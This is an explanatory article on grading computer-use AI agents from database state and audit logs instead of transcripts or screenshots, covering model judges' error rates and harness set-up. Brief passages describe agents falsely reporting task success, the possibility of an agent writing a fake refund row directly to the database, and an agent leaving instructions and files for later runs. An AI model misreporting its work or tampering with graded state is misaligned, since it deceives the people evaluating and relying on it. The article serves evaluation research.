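# Grading computer-use agents from database state and audit logs

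## Computer-use agents and the evidence a run leaves behind

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in software through the interface made for people. It reads the screen, clicks and types, and sometimes calls tools, which are functions the software offers to other programs. People who build or buy these agents need to know whether an agent did what the instruction required, both to compare agents and to train them. They can read the agent's own report, look at screenshots, or ask another AI model to judge. They can also disregard the agent's report and inspect what the application recorded in its database and logs. This last method comes from software testing, and research benchmarks have adopted large parts of it since 2023.

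Most computer-use tasks are mundane. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* describes an unattended Mac Mini on which an agent reads a version number in Terminal, looks up a release year in Safari and creates a reminder. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the desktop benchmark OSWorld and found that most of its tasks would take a person only a few minutes.

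### Tasks, runs and benchmarks

A task consists of an instruction, a starting state of the software and a rule for deciding whether the result is right. A run is one agent's attempt at one task, from the starting state until the agent stops. A benchmark is a set of tasks with the software they need and the code that grades them. Its headline score is usually the share of runs that pass.

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2024) formalizes the loop for its 369 tasks on a real Ubuntu desktop. It models each task as a partially observable Markov decision process with states S, observations O and actions A, in which the agent never sees the full state. At step t, the agent receives an observation o_t, which is the instruction plus a screenshot, a text description of the elements on the screen, or both. It then takes an action a_t, such as a click at pixel (300, 540), and a transition function T: S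 × A → S gives the next state. The loop runs until the agent outputs DONE, outputs FAIL because it judges the task infeasible, or reaches a step limit, which was 15 in the paper's experiments. A reward function R: S × A → [0, 1] then grades the run.

R takes the state as an argument, which matters for grading. The agent has to work from observations, but a grader with access to the machine can work from the state itself. A grader who has only screenshots may not be able to compute R, because many different states can look the same on screen.

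### A refund that may not exist

Take a small web shop and the instruction "Cancel order 1042 and refund it to the card it was paid with." The shop's `orders` table starts with two rows, both from the same customer:

| id | customer | status | amount | card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1042 | 7 | paid | 80.00 | A |
| 1043 | 7 | paid | 35.00 | B |

Two more tables, `refunds` and `outbox`, start empty. The shop adds a row to `refunds` for every refund it issues, with an order number, an amount and a card. `outbox` holds messages waiting to be sent, such as a confirmation e-mail to the customer. Order 1043 is not part of the task, but it is included because an agent can easily click the wrong line in a list.

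The closest published parallel is the retail half of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of customer-service conversations. The agent has a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and it cancels, modifies, returns and exchanges orders for simulated customers. It calls functions where a computer-use agent would click, but the grading problem is much the same.

Suppose the agent works through the shop's pages and stops, and the last screenshot shows a green banner, "Refund submitted". In this shop the page draws the banner as soon as the browser has sent the form. Nothing in the picture depends on what the server did afterwards, so all of the following are possible behind it:

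| Rows in `refunds` | Status of order 1042 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1042, 80.00, card A | cancelled | The agent did the task |
| none | cancelled | The server rejected the refund after the banner appeared |
| none | cancelled | A background job has yet to write the row |
| 1042, 80.00, card B | cancelled | The money went to the wrong card |
| 1043, 35.00, card B | paid | The agent refunded the wrong order |

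The query `SELECT order_id, amount, card FROM refunds` separates most of these cases. It shows whether a refund row exists when it runs, which the banner cannot show. The rejected refund and the delayed one both leave the table empty at that point, so the grader has to wait for the job to finish or check a log to tell them apart.

### Who writes the evidence

A run leaves four kinds of evidence, which differ mainly in what writes them and how much the agent controls their contents.

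The transcript is the agent-side record of a run, containing the agent's messages, reasoning, actions and tool results. It is saved by the harness, the program that feeds observations to the agent and executes its actions. The agent writes the messages and reasoning itself, so it can write "I have cancelled order 1042 and refunded 80.00" whether or not any refund exists. Tool results are stronger evidence because the harness copies them from the application, but they cover only what the agent chose to look up. Transcripts can also be incomplete. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* that when logs omit screenshots, tool responses, timestamps or state changes, it can become impossible to diagnose the run later.

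Screenshots are more neutral evidence, because the application draws the screen and the harness captures it. But the agent still decides which page is open, how far down it has scrolled and when the last screenshot is taken. If it never opens the refund history, no screenshot will show it. The same is true of the text versions of the screen, such as the page's HTML, that many harnesses store with the image.

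Stored application state is what the application's own code writes to its database, files and settings. The agent's task is to change this state, but the evidence is protected if the agent can do so only through operations that the application permits. Yao and colleagues enforce this strictly by hiding the database from the agent, which can read or write it only through a fixed list of functions. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) calls a check against such internal state "privileged verification" and describes it as deterministic and tamper-proof. It is tamper-proof only while the agent has no other way to change the state, and on an OSWorld desktop the agent often has one. Epoch AI estimates that a terminal alone is enough for about 15% of the tasks, and that terminal commands and Python scripts can replace much of the clicking in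 another 30%, so an agent may write directly to the file that the grader will open. That is legitimate when the file is the product that the user wanted. It would be a serious problem in the shop, where an agent with the database password could insert a row into `refunds` without refunding anyone.

Server-side logs are records that the application or the database writes as events happen. An audit log is a server-side log that records who did what to which record, and when. The agent's actions trigger entries, but the agent cannot choose their wording, and it cannot delete them if the log is out of its reach. Logs preserve details that the final state loses, such as whether the agent's account or a member of staff issued a refund. They also take more work to set up. AndroidEnv, an earlier platform for training Android agents, relied on logging statements that developers added to an app's source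 code for each task. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie et al., 2024), a benchmark of phone tasks, instead reads the device's stored state, so that it can cover apps whose source code is unavailable and reuse the same checking code across apps.

### The oracle problem

Even with good evidence, a grader still needs a way to decide what counts as correct, a problem software testers have studied for decades. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, gives the example of a function that should return true for leap years. If the function returns false for 1900, a tester who wants to check that result needs to know that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. That rule has to come from somewhere other than the function's output. Testers use the term "oracle" for whatever determines whether an output is correct.

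The term "test oracle" goes back to William Howden in 1978. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes the oracle problem as the difficulty of telling a system's desired behaviour for a given input from behaviour that may be incorrect. It defines a test oracle as a function that takes a sequence of stimuli and observations and returns true or false. The function may be partial, giving no answer for some sequences. Observations include anything a tester can measure, and the survey explicitly lists database state among them. A partial survey had already covered log file analysis in 2001.

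Barr and colleagues define an oracle's errors against a ground truth G, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. An oracle D is sound if D(a) implies G(a), meaning that everything it accepts is correct, and complete if G(a) implies D(a), meaning that it accepts everything that is correct. In general, no oracle is both sound and complete.

Chen (2026) applies this vocabulary to agent benchmarks in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*. The tasks are the test cases, the agent is the system under test, and the benchmark's grading function is the oracle. The shop is therefore the measuring apparatus, and the grader reads its database to test the agent rather than the shop.

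A state oracle is code that grades a run by reading the application's stored data after the run, or before and after it. A model judge is a language model, or a model that also takes images, that reads the transcript or the screenshots and judges whether the agent did the task. Either can produce a false pass, which is a failed run marked as a success, or a false fail, which is a successful run marked as a failure. False passes make an oracle unsound, and false fails make it incomplete. These terms replace "false positive" and "false negative", which are used inconsistently. In *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026), a false negative is a failed test reported as passed, whereas Dong and colleagues use "evaluator false negative" for a correct run that the checker rejects.

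Epoch AI's review of OSWorld has an example of each error, both from scripted checks with no model involved. In one task, the user complains that a spreadsheet's cells are too big and asks the agent to zoom out a little. The script tests only whether the zoom level went down, so an agent that shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% gets a false pass. Another task is to find rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month. Its script also requires a time of noon on both days, which the instruction never mentions, so an agent that picks any other hour gets a false fail.

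Such cases are why the term "verifier-independent" needs care. It describes a verdict that doesn't depend on a model judge or on anything the agent says about itself. A state oracle is still a verifier in the wide sense, because it is a program that verifies, and its code can be wrong. Chen argues that its mistakes are particularly easy to miss because benchmark builders treat the grading function as the definition of success and so don't test it.

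The definition allows a check to grade the agent's answers. In one τ-bench task, the customer wants to know how much money each of two options would save, and the grading code searches the agent's replies for "54.04" and "41.64". Those figures are part of what the customer asked for, and code can compare them with a reference. A verifier-independent check gives no credit for a statement like "I have issued the refund", which is the agent's account of its own conduct.

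### How benchmarks came to check state

Many early benchmarks compared the agent's actions, step by step, with a recording of a person doing the task, which penalises an agent that finds another correct route. Of the 23 earlier datasets and environments that Rawles and colleagues tabulated, eight had no method for rewarding a finished task. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, graded 812 tasks on self-hosted websites by what they called functional correctness. If the instruction is to place an order, for example, the code verifies that an order has been placed. However, many of WebArena's checks read a page or a URL instead of the database, and it used GPT-4 to compare free-form answers with a reference. Several benchmarks in 2024 checked the resulting state more directly. *WorkArena* (2024) queries the database of ServiceNow, an enterprise platform, for the records that the agent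 created. OSWorld runs scripts over the files and settings of a virtual machine, and AndroidWorld does the equivalent for 116 tasks in 20 phone apps. τ-bench compares the whole final database with the one that a correct solution would leave. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) defends this approach on the ground that different routes can be correct if they end in the same state. AppWorld's agents write programs to operate nine simulated everyday apps. Its tests check the final database against handwritten assertions (*ProST*, 2025) and cover unintended changes as well as completion (*When Interfaces Speak*, 2026).

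Most current benchmarks check internal state in some form. Of the ten that D'Oro and colleagues rated in May 2026, seven do so fully, one does so partly and two do not. WebArena's successor, WebArena-Verified, has audited tasks, and *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) reports that its evaluators are deterministic. But Dong and colleagues note that newer benchmarks, with tasks that can take a person more than an hour, have begun to add graded rubrics and model judges that read the whole run, and that someone has to validate each added judge.

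## What model judges miss when they read transcripts and screenshots

A model judge doesn't need access to the application's database, so it can grade runs even on software that someone else owns. It can replace a query on the shop's `refunds` table only if the recording of the run contains the answer and the judge reads it correctly. Better models have made judges better at reading recordings, but they still can't read a row that never appeared on screen.

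### From recording to verdict

Judges differ in how much of the recording they read. *CUAAudit* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) studies the simplest design, in which the model receives the instruction and the final screenshot and answers "done" or "not done".

Most judges see more than that, but a run can produce a hundred screenshots, so someone has to choose which ones go into the prompt. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares three judges for web tasks. The judge from the WebVoyager benchmark gets the agent's final answer and all the screenshots, or the last 30 of a longer run, but no action history. WebJudge gets the full action history and the screenshots that a model rates most relevant, but not the final answer, because the agent may have made it up. The paper's own judge, the Universal Verifier, gets the action history and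 the final answer, and selects screenshots separately for each requirement.

On the shop task, the Universal Verifier would work roughly as follows. Before seeing the run, a model writes a rubric, or list of criteria, from the instruction alone, so that the agent's actions can't influence the criteria. Here they might be that order 1042 is cancelled, the refund is for 80.00 and the money goes to card A. The verifier then rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, which gives a (T + 1) × N matrix of scores for T actions and N criteria. For each criterion, it takes the k most relevant screenshots and extracts what they show. It scores the rubric once from the actions alone and once with the screenshots, and a mismatch can expose an invented claim. A separate pass looks for side effects that nobody requested. Finally, the verifier judges whether a reasonable user would consider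 the task done, and several copies running in parallel can vote on this.

The procedure is careful, but every step selects or weighs screenshots and text from the run. If the page shows a "Refund submitted" banner and the server then rejects the refund, the most relevant screenshot for the refund criterion is probably the one showing the banner.

### What the recording leaves out

Whether an agent completed its task may depend on a file, a configuration setting or a background process. Cui, Huang and colleagues point out in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) that even human reviewers struggle to judge such cases from the screen.

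In one STAGE-Claw task, the agent had to create calendar events but instead wrote an .ics file, the format calendar programs use to exchange events. Such a file can hold the right titles and times, but the events don't appear in the user's calendar until somebody imports it. A judge can miss this even when the transcript truthfully records that the agent saved the file, whereas a query on the calendar's event store returns no rows.

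A judge can also err when the result is hidden or appears only briefly. *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 181 office tasks that mostly span several Windows programs, reports both errors in its own judge. The judge gives a false pass when the action history looks successful but another window covers the place where the result should be visible. It gives a false fail when the agent reaches the required state briefly and then minimizes or switches the window. In the shop, an agent that opens the refund history, scrolls past the new row and returns to the order list could lose credit in the same way.

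In one WindowsWorld task, the agent must open `config.json` in VS Code, format it with the built-in formatter and save it. Code can read the file from disk and check whether the saved JSON is properly indented, while a model judge has to infer the save from the look of the editor window. But the file doesn't show whether the agent used the formatter or retyped the indentation by hand, and the action history is better evidence for that.

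*Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) assembles a set of videos of agent runs for training judges, partly from 30 agents' attempts at 361 OSWorld tasks. Video can show a judge some of what screenshots miss, such as a window that was open for a moment, but it can't show a rejected refund that the page never mentioned.

The agent's own account also misleads judges. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on runs that people had labelled and found that the judges share a lenient bias. They accept "false successes", runs in which the agent declares the task complete although it has failed, far more often than they reject successful runs. *OSReward* concludes that judges rely more on the agent's narrative than on the screen.

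Removing the agent's text from a judge's prompt doesn't always improve grading. Cui and colleagues compared a judge that sees only screenshots with one that also reads the full action history, including the agent's text. On runs by UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a weak agent, adding the history lowered agreement with human labels from 86.7% to 85.3%. On runs by the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised agreement from 83.7% to 84.7%. Each difference is only four or five runs in 361, but the results fit the idea that an agent's text helps a judge when the agent is usually right and misleads it when the agent is often wrong.

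Some errors begin in the software that feeds the judge. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a post by the data company Scale AI about its own graders, describes a judge that gave a score of 0.5 to a financial memo known to be perfect. The extraction step had passed on the text and tables but dropped the charts. The judge still marked the chart items as correct, while stating that it could not verify them. After the team added a step that processed the images, the same memo scored 0.98. The team also submitted three byte-identical copies of one output, which scored 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175 because a judge samples its answer. A code check returned the same score each time.

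### How often judges are wrong

A judge's false-pass rate is the share of failed runs that it passes, and its false-fail rate is the share of successful runs that it fails. Calculating either rate requires a reference verdict for every run, and the studies get these verdicts from different sources.

Rosset and colleagues had in-house experts label 140 runs and annotators hired through the company Browserbase label another 106, with at least two annotators per run. All the runs came from one web agent, Fara-7B. The table gives the error rates for judging whether the user's goal was achieved.

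| Judge | Model | False passes, in-house set | False fails, in-house set | False passes, Browserbase set | False fails, Browserbase set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

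In the paper's main comparison, the older judges have false-pass rates of at least 45% and 22%, while the new judge's rate is nearly zero. Much of that gap on the in-house set comes from the model behind the judge. When WebVoyager's judge runs on GPT-5.2 with the same design, its false-pass rate falls from 45% to 10%, but it then rejects 44% of the runs that succeeded.

Rosset and colleagues attribute the Universal Verifier's remaining advantage to its design. Results on their in-house set support this, since the verifier makes fewer errors of both kinds than either upgraded judge. But they developed it against that set, over 32 experiments, so the Browserbase set is the fairer test. On the Browserbase set, the verifier passes far fewer failed runs than the upgraded judges but rejects more successful ones, so some of its advantage comes from being stricter.

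These differences change published scores. On GPT-5's WebVoyager runs, the benchmark's own judge passed 90.6% and the Universal Verifier passed 71.0%. On Fara-7B's runs, they passed 74.6% and 37.9%, respectively. The Universal Verifier is also a model judge, so the gaps measure disagreement between judges rather than proven error.

OSReward has broader coverage, with 1,019 runs on the web, Android, Windows and Ubuntu, of which 57% failed. Three people independently labelled each run after reading every screenshot, thought and action, and two senior reviewers resolved disagreements. On a hard subset of 284 runs, the best judge scored below 70% and the average judge scored 52%. That subset came mostly from runs on which the annotators had disagreed, so 52% shouldn't be taken as typical. But it suggests that judges are little help in the cases where people most want a second opinion.

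Li and colleagues report the most reassuring results. They compared their Qwen3-VL-Plus judge with the consensus of two annotators on 100 tasks containing 518 intermediate checkpoints. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when two graders always agree, was 0.87 for the checkpoints and 0.83 for the final verdicts. However, the annotators graded from the execution trajectory, as the judge did.

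The same limit applies to the labels behind the Universal Verifier's table and to OSReward. All three studies compare a model's reading of a recording with a person's. The shop's premature banner could lead both the person and the model to pass a failed run, and that would count as agreement. People also miss things that are in the recording. When Rosset and colleagues showed the Browserbase annotators the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasons, the annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome judgements. Nearly all of these changes were from success to failure, because the verifier had identified a problem the annotators had overlooked.

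Sumyk and Kosovan avoided human labels and took each benchmark's official verdict as the truth. They tested five models on three operating systems, using the instruction and the final screenshot:

| Judge | macOSWorld (macOS) | Windows Agent Arena (Windows) | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 71% | 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 75% | 79% |
| Three open models | 82–87% | 66–69% | 68–73% |

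These models are old, and accuracy alone can mislead. If three-quarters of the runs in a benchmark fail, a judge that answers "not done" every time is 75% accurate. The official verdicts are also sometimes wrong, so a judge that sensibly rejected the over-shrunk spreadsheet in OSWorld's zoom task would be marked wrong. OSReward's pilot study found that even the best judges disagree with the benchmarks' own checkers on roughly a quarter of desktop verdicts, and either the judge or the checker may be wrong in those cases.

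### Where a judge is the better choice

The main argument for model judges is that they can grade tasks when a checker has no access to the application's state. Someone who tests an agent on a real airline's website can't query the airline's database. Most of OSReward's web tasks run on live sites for realism, and no checker can inspect an application when only an old recording of it remains. Sun and colleagues also included open-ended tasks that a rule-based checker can't decide, because users ask for such things. A judge that reads images is suited to assessing whether a slide looks balanced, for example.

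Judges can also explain why an agent failed, whereas a missing row in an orders table doesn't show whether the site blocked the agent or the agent gave up. The Universal Verifier scores the agent's process separately from the outcome, so an agent that finds the right product but is then blocked by a login wall can earn full marks for process while failing on outcome.

AgentRewardBench, a 2025 study by Lù and colleagues, found that the rule-based checks in common web benchmarks under-report success. According to Rosset and colleagues' summary, it also found no model judge with a precision above 70% on its 1,302 expert-labelled runs, which means that at least three in ten of the runs each judge passed were failures. The expert labels are open to dispute as well. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 runs that the experts had marked successful and considered eight of them failures under their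 own stricter guidelines.

Sun and colleagues say that the few judges accurate enough to trust are too expensive for the millions of verdicts that evaluation and training require. They trained two smaller open judges, OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B, that come closest to the reliable ones at a thirtieth to a sixtieth of the price. If the grader controls the application, a database query costs even less once someone has written and tested it.

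### Verifiers that open the application

A third option, between the fixed query and the passive judge, is a model that inspects the application after the run has ended. Cui and colleagues built one called VAGEN. It starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's operations, from which another model has removed the agent's plans and reasoning. If those aren't enough to judge the run, it retrieves earlier screenshots. It probes the live environment only after that, by running shell commands or Python code or by clicking through the interface. On a shop task, it could open the order page and look for the refund even if the agent had never done so.

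The design relies on checking being easier than doing. Cui and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55.9% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a revised OSWorld, as the actor and reached 83.1% as the verifier of such runs. On AndroidWorld the figures were 62.1% and 93.1%. The comparison favors the verifier, because a yes-or-no verdict has a high baseline that the actor's task lacks. A verifier that passed every run would have agreed with the OSWorld scripts 55.9% of the time.

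VAGEN agreed with the benchmark's test scripts 83.1% of the time and with human labels on the same benchmark 92.9% of the time. The VAGEN paper attributes the difference to scripts that reject correct runs. Looking inside the application roughly halves the rate of false passes. The paper's precision and recall against the human labels work out to a false-pass rate of about 12% for VAGEN, compared with about 24% for a judge that reads screenshots and the action history.

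VAGEN's gain came mostly from operating the interface. Removing every tool for interacting with the environment lowered agreement with the scripts from 83.1% to 78.5%, while removing only the shell and Python lowered it by about one point. Evidently, a verifier can find many details on a live page that are missing from old screenshots. But a verifier that clicks can also change what it is inspecting, so in part of their experiments Cui and colleagues barred it from actions that would alter key evidence.

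*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author as OSReward, sets stricter rules on what counts as evidence. Its verifier explores the application before writing a rubric, to learn, for example, where a notes app stores its notes. It then labels a finding "attested" if it comes from observing the application, such as through a database query or a screenshot taken after the action. The agent's completion message is only "asserted", which means it can suggest where to look next but can't by itself satisfy a requirement. On a live machine, one attested reading from stored data is enough to confirm a requirement, but refuting one takes two separate checks. Otherwise, the verifier abstains.

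The team measured it against the benchmarks' official checkers, with the same Gemini model behind every method:

| Benchmark | False passes: screenshot judge | False passes: model-written script | False passes: VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% |

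The comparison counts an abstention as a fail, so abstaining can't add a false pass but can cause a successful run to be marked as failed. On OSWorld, VeriCUA passed 71.3% of the successful runs, and the model-written scripts passed 78.1%. Someone collecting good runs may accept losing some of them to avoid false passes, but someone publishing a success rate would have to report the undecided runs.

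On AndroidWorld, the verifier decided more runs when it could read stored data with code as well as inspect the interface, and false passes did not increase. Every additional correct decision relied on a file or an application's data store.

The model-written scripts in the middle column also read application state, but they did little better than the screenshot judge. Access to stored data helps little unless a script checks the right fact. A model wrote these scripts without first exploring the application, so some of them checked the wrong place, especially in ScienceBoard's scientific software. Shi and colleagues found a related weakness in document checks written by coding models. When they corrupted the most important number in each of 38 deliverables, none of the 38 checks failed the damaged document.

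An inspecting verifier can't check the state of a closed application, because it needs access to the stored data. On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA ran with root access (full administrator rights) and could read every store that the official checker reads. A builder with that much access could write a query for each task by hand. VeriCUA saves the builder that work, but it relies on a model to choose the checks and interpret some of the results. Its verdict rests on better evidence than a screenshot judge's, but still depends on that model.

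Given only recordings, VeriCUA is still more accurate than three simpler judges, scoring 70.4% on OSReward's hard subset against their 57.4% to 65.7%. It searches the frames more thoroughly than they do. But on 23% of the WebArena recordings its search was inconclusive, and it fell back on the kind of one-pass judgement it was built to improve on.

### Choosing the evidence

The choice between a model judge and a database check depends on who controls the application. If the grader can read the tables, it makes little sense to have a model guess their contents from screenshots. The model is better used to judge wording, layout and other qualities that the database doesn't record.

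| Access to the database | What should decide the verdict | Role for a model | Order 1042 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open: the grader can query it before and after the run | A state oracle, with audit logs where order or authorship matters | Grade only what the stored data can't express | Query `orders` and `refunds` |
| Partly open: some files, exports or staff pages are readable | Code checks on every readable record | Inspect the rest after the run, with read-only access, and abstain if it stays unsettled | Open the refund history from a staff account |
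| Closed: a live third-party site or an old recording | A model judge whose false passes and false fails the grader has measured on human-labelled runs | Read the whole recording and treat the agent's claims as unproven | Look for the refund history in the screenshots; the banner alone leaves the refund unproven |

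## Preparing an application whose state can be read reliably

A correct query on the shop's `refunds` table can still give a misleading result if it runs before the refund job has finished or finds a row that an earlier run left behind. To prevent this, the tester follows the same steps in every run: seed the data, fix the clock and the random seeds, isolate the run, take a snapshot, let the agent act, wait for background jobs, read the committed data over a fresh connection, take a second snapshot, and reset.

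### Before the agent starts

Seeding means loading the same known rows before each run. The shop's script empties all three tables and inserts orders 1042 and 1043. Without seeding, the tester can't write down the right result in advance. In *Copy-on-Write Scoring*, Roy and Hölzel (2026) tested agents on the project-management program Plane with instructions such as "find every backlog issue labelled 'bug' and move it to 'Todo'". Such instructions had one correct result only because they had first loaded a fixed set of 63 issues.

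The tester should set the server's clock to a fixed starting time before each run, because applications have rules about dates. If the shop accepts refunds for 30 days after purchase, order 1042 can't be refunded after that, and the task becomes impossible. The clock should run from the starting time, because a job scheduled to start in five minutes would never start on a frozen clock. The tester should also fix random seeds, because otherwise generated values such as confirmation codes would differ between runs for reasons unrelated to the agent. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), a benchmark of 1,800 tasks on ten simulated websites, stores a world seed with each task so that the same actions always have the same results. Scores can still vary between runs because the agent's model may choose different actions.

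Each run also needs its own copy of the data. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, tested runs that shared a service by replaying fixed tool calls in pairs, with no model involved. Run A asked a local service to write a value after a delay, and run B then started with fresh task data but used the same service. In all 150 pairs with a delay above zero, out of 200 pairs in total, A's late write replaced B's value and B failed. This never happened when the two runs stored their values under separate keys, or when the tester waited for A's write, restored the service and checked it before starting B.

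Casheekar and Tangirala added the delays deliberately, so their counts show how the fault works but don't measure how common it is. But they also cite a UK AI Security Institute report of an agent that left behind instructions and files, which later runs found and used. Data shared between runs also undermines statistics that treat runs as independent, such as τ-bench's pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task.

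The tester takes the first snapshot, a copy of the monitored tables and files, after the application has started and the agent's account is logged in. Programs often write rows at start-up, such as session records, and comparing the final state with the seed script would wrongly attribute those rows to the agent. The tester also confirms at this point that the set-up works. *SWE-Residual* (2026), which tests coding agents on work that another agent has begun, accepts a starting state only if the harness can connect to it, the agent can run commands in it and the grading code can run on it. A zero caused by a crash in the grading code doesn't count as a failed attempt.

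### After the agent stops

The application may still be processing the agent's requests when the agent stops. In the other half of their experiment, Casheekar and Tangirala replayed a run that ended as soon as the service acknowledged a write. The service carried out the write 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds later. Scoring as soon as the run ended gave 0 successes in 150 runs, while waiting for the write gave 150 in 150.

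In the shop, the harness should therefore watch the job queue until every job the run started has completed or failed. A fixed pause of a few seconds is easier to program but too short whenever the server is slow. The wait also needs a deadline, after which the harness can either cancel any open job and confirm the cancellation, or report the run as unresolved. The tester has to decide in advance whether the refund must exist when the agent stops or only within, say, ten minutes, because these are different tasks.

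A grader could also read data that the application later rolls back. Databases group writes into transactions, and the application either commits all the writes in a transaction or undoes them all by rolling it back. Suppose the shop cancels order 1042 and inserts the refund row in one transaction, then rolls it back because the card processor refuses the payment. A grader that shares the application's connection could read the row before the rollback and pass the run. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, returns only committed rows to a separate connection. That connection should also be new, because one with a transaction open since before the run may keep returning old data. Reading through the application's own data layer may also return old data if that layer caches objects.

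In PostgreSQL, the grader can read all three tables as they stood at a single moment:

```sql
BEGIN TRANSACTION ISOLATION LEVEL REPEATABLE READ READ ONLY;
SELECT * FROM orders;
SELECT * FROM refunds;
SELECT * FROM outbox;
COMMIT;
```

Without the first line, a job that commits between two of the queries could give the grader an old order row and a new refund row.

The results form the second snapshot, which the checking code compares with the first. Reintjes, Chand and colleagues (2026), in *LegacyWorld*, followed much of this procedure for 28 tasks in Windows programs, including dental and clinical software. In one run, an agent tasked with adding a patient reported success and returned a plausible record. But the stored row held the insurance number 4212505 instead of the required 1234567890, so the run failed the database check.

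The second snapshot should be complete before any grading code runs, because that code can change what later code reads. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found this problem in AppWorld, a benchmark of nine simulated apps. After the grading code ran, some of AppWorld's data classes pointed to the input database instead of the one the agent had changed, so an export contained the wrong data. In one set of 68 replays that had matched their originals, exporting after grading made ten look like mismatches. Liu and Lu found no evidence that AppWorld's grades were wrong.

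The last step is to reset the environment. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for running agent evaluations, requires this of every environment because later tasks can otherwise inherit hidden state, making results depend on task order. A reset can restore a disk snapshot, clear temporary folders or restart services. LegacyWorld's virtual machines keep all changes in a temporary layer, which the harness discards after grading.

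Even a thorough reset fails if an old job is still pending on a shared service, since the job can write its row afterward. The tester has to finish or cancel such jobs before restoring and checking the data. Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed the public documentation of ten agent benchmarks and found that it covered resets more often than unfinished operations.

### Four ways to reach the state

A grader can read stored data through several channels, and each has its own typical failure.

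| Channel | In the shop | Main advantage | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct SQL | Query `refunds` | Exact values, including columns that no page displays | A new version moves or renames a table |
| The application's programming interface (API) | Request order 1042 as data | Often survives changes to the tables | It omits fields, or returns a cached answer |
| Files and settings | Open an exported receipt | The only record that many desktop programs keep | The program hasn't saved its latest changes |
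| Purpose-built inspection endpoint | Ask a test-only address whether the refund exists | One interface for many checks, which can include data held in memory | Someone has to write, test and protect it |

Scale AI's simulated websites have an endpoint of the last kind. A tester sends checks to the endpoint in a structured format, such as a requirement that the `orders` table has a new record with the status "completed". The endpoint can also check a log of clicks and form entries.

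For order 1042, the tester can query the tables directly and check the results against the API. If the table holds a refund that the API doesn't return, the tester should find out why before trusting either.

### OpenComputer and its repair loop

Writing inspection code for one shop is manageable, but a benchmark of desktop programs needs it for dozens of applications. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent write it for 33. Each application gets a Python module that runs inside the test machine and returns structured data in response to commands. The coding agent lists what it could inspect in the application and picks a reliable channel for each item. The channel may be the debugging protocol for a browser, or LibreOffice's programming interface or the saved file for an office document. The agent then tests each command on the live application, with cases that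 should pass and cases that should fail.

Such tests can share the mistaken assumptions of the code they test, so OpenComputer adds a repair loop based on real runs:

1. A strong computer-use agent attempts about 15 easy or medium tasks per application, and the system freezes each run and its final state.
2. A language model reads the run and judges every criterion, while the checker separately grades the same final state.
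3. A comparison step lists the disagreements and attributes each one to the checker or to another cause, such as a genuine failure by the agent.
4. Where the checker is at fault, the system may change its code, its commands or their documentation. It can't change the run, the task or the expected result.
5. The new checker grades the frozen state again, for up to three rounds of repair.

In one frozen run, the agent had to import three images into the photo program darktable, tag them and rate them. The model judged all ten criteria satisfied, but the checker failed four that concerned the tag. It looked for the tag definitions in `library.db`, but the current version of darktable keeps them in `data.db`. The query stopped with a missing-table error, which the checker counted as a missing tag. The repaired checker passed all ten criteria. A grader can avoid this kind of false fail by reporting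 a query that can't run as an error, not as a failed requirement.

The checker and the model judge disagreed at least once in 159 of 450 calibration runs. The comparison step attributed the disagreement to the checker in 76 of these, and the loop repaired 68. On 120 runs with human labels, the checkers' agreement with the labels rose from 85.2% to 94.1%. The model judge agreed with the labels on 95 of the 120 runs, or 79%.

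A judge that is less accurate than the checker can still improve it by pointing out places to investigate. But the loop can't find errors that the judge and checker share, and if the comparison step wrongly accepts the judge's verdict, it can damage a correct checker. The human labels suggest that the repairs did more good than harm.

The finished benchmark has 1,000 tasks with an average of 6.9 checks each. The task generator proposes goals before it takes the available commands into account, and the system adds commands where it can, so that the benchmark isn't limited to what is easy to check. Wei and colleagues still excluded 17 tasks with criteria that code couldn't check, such as whether an arrow in a Draw.io diagram properly connects two boxes.

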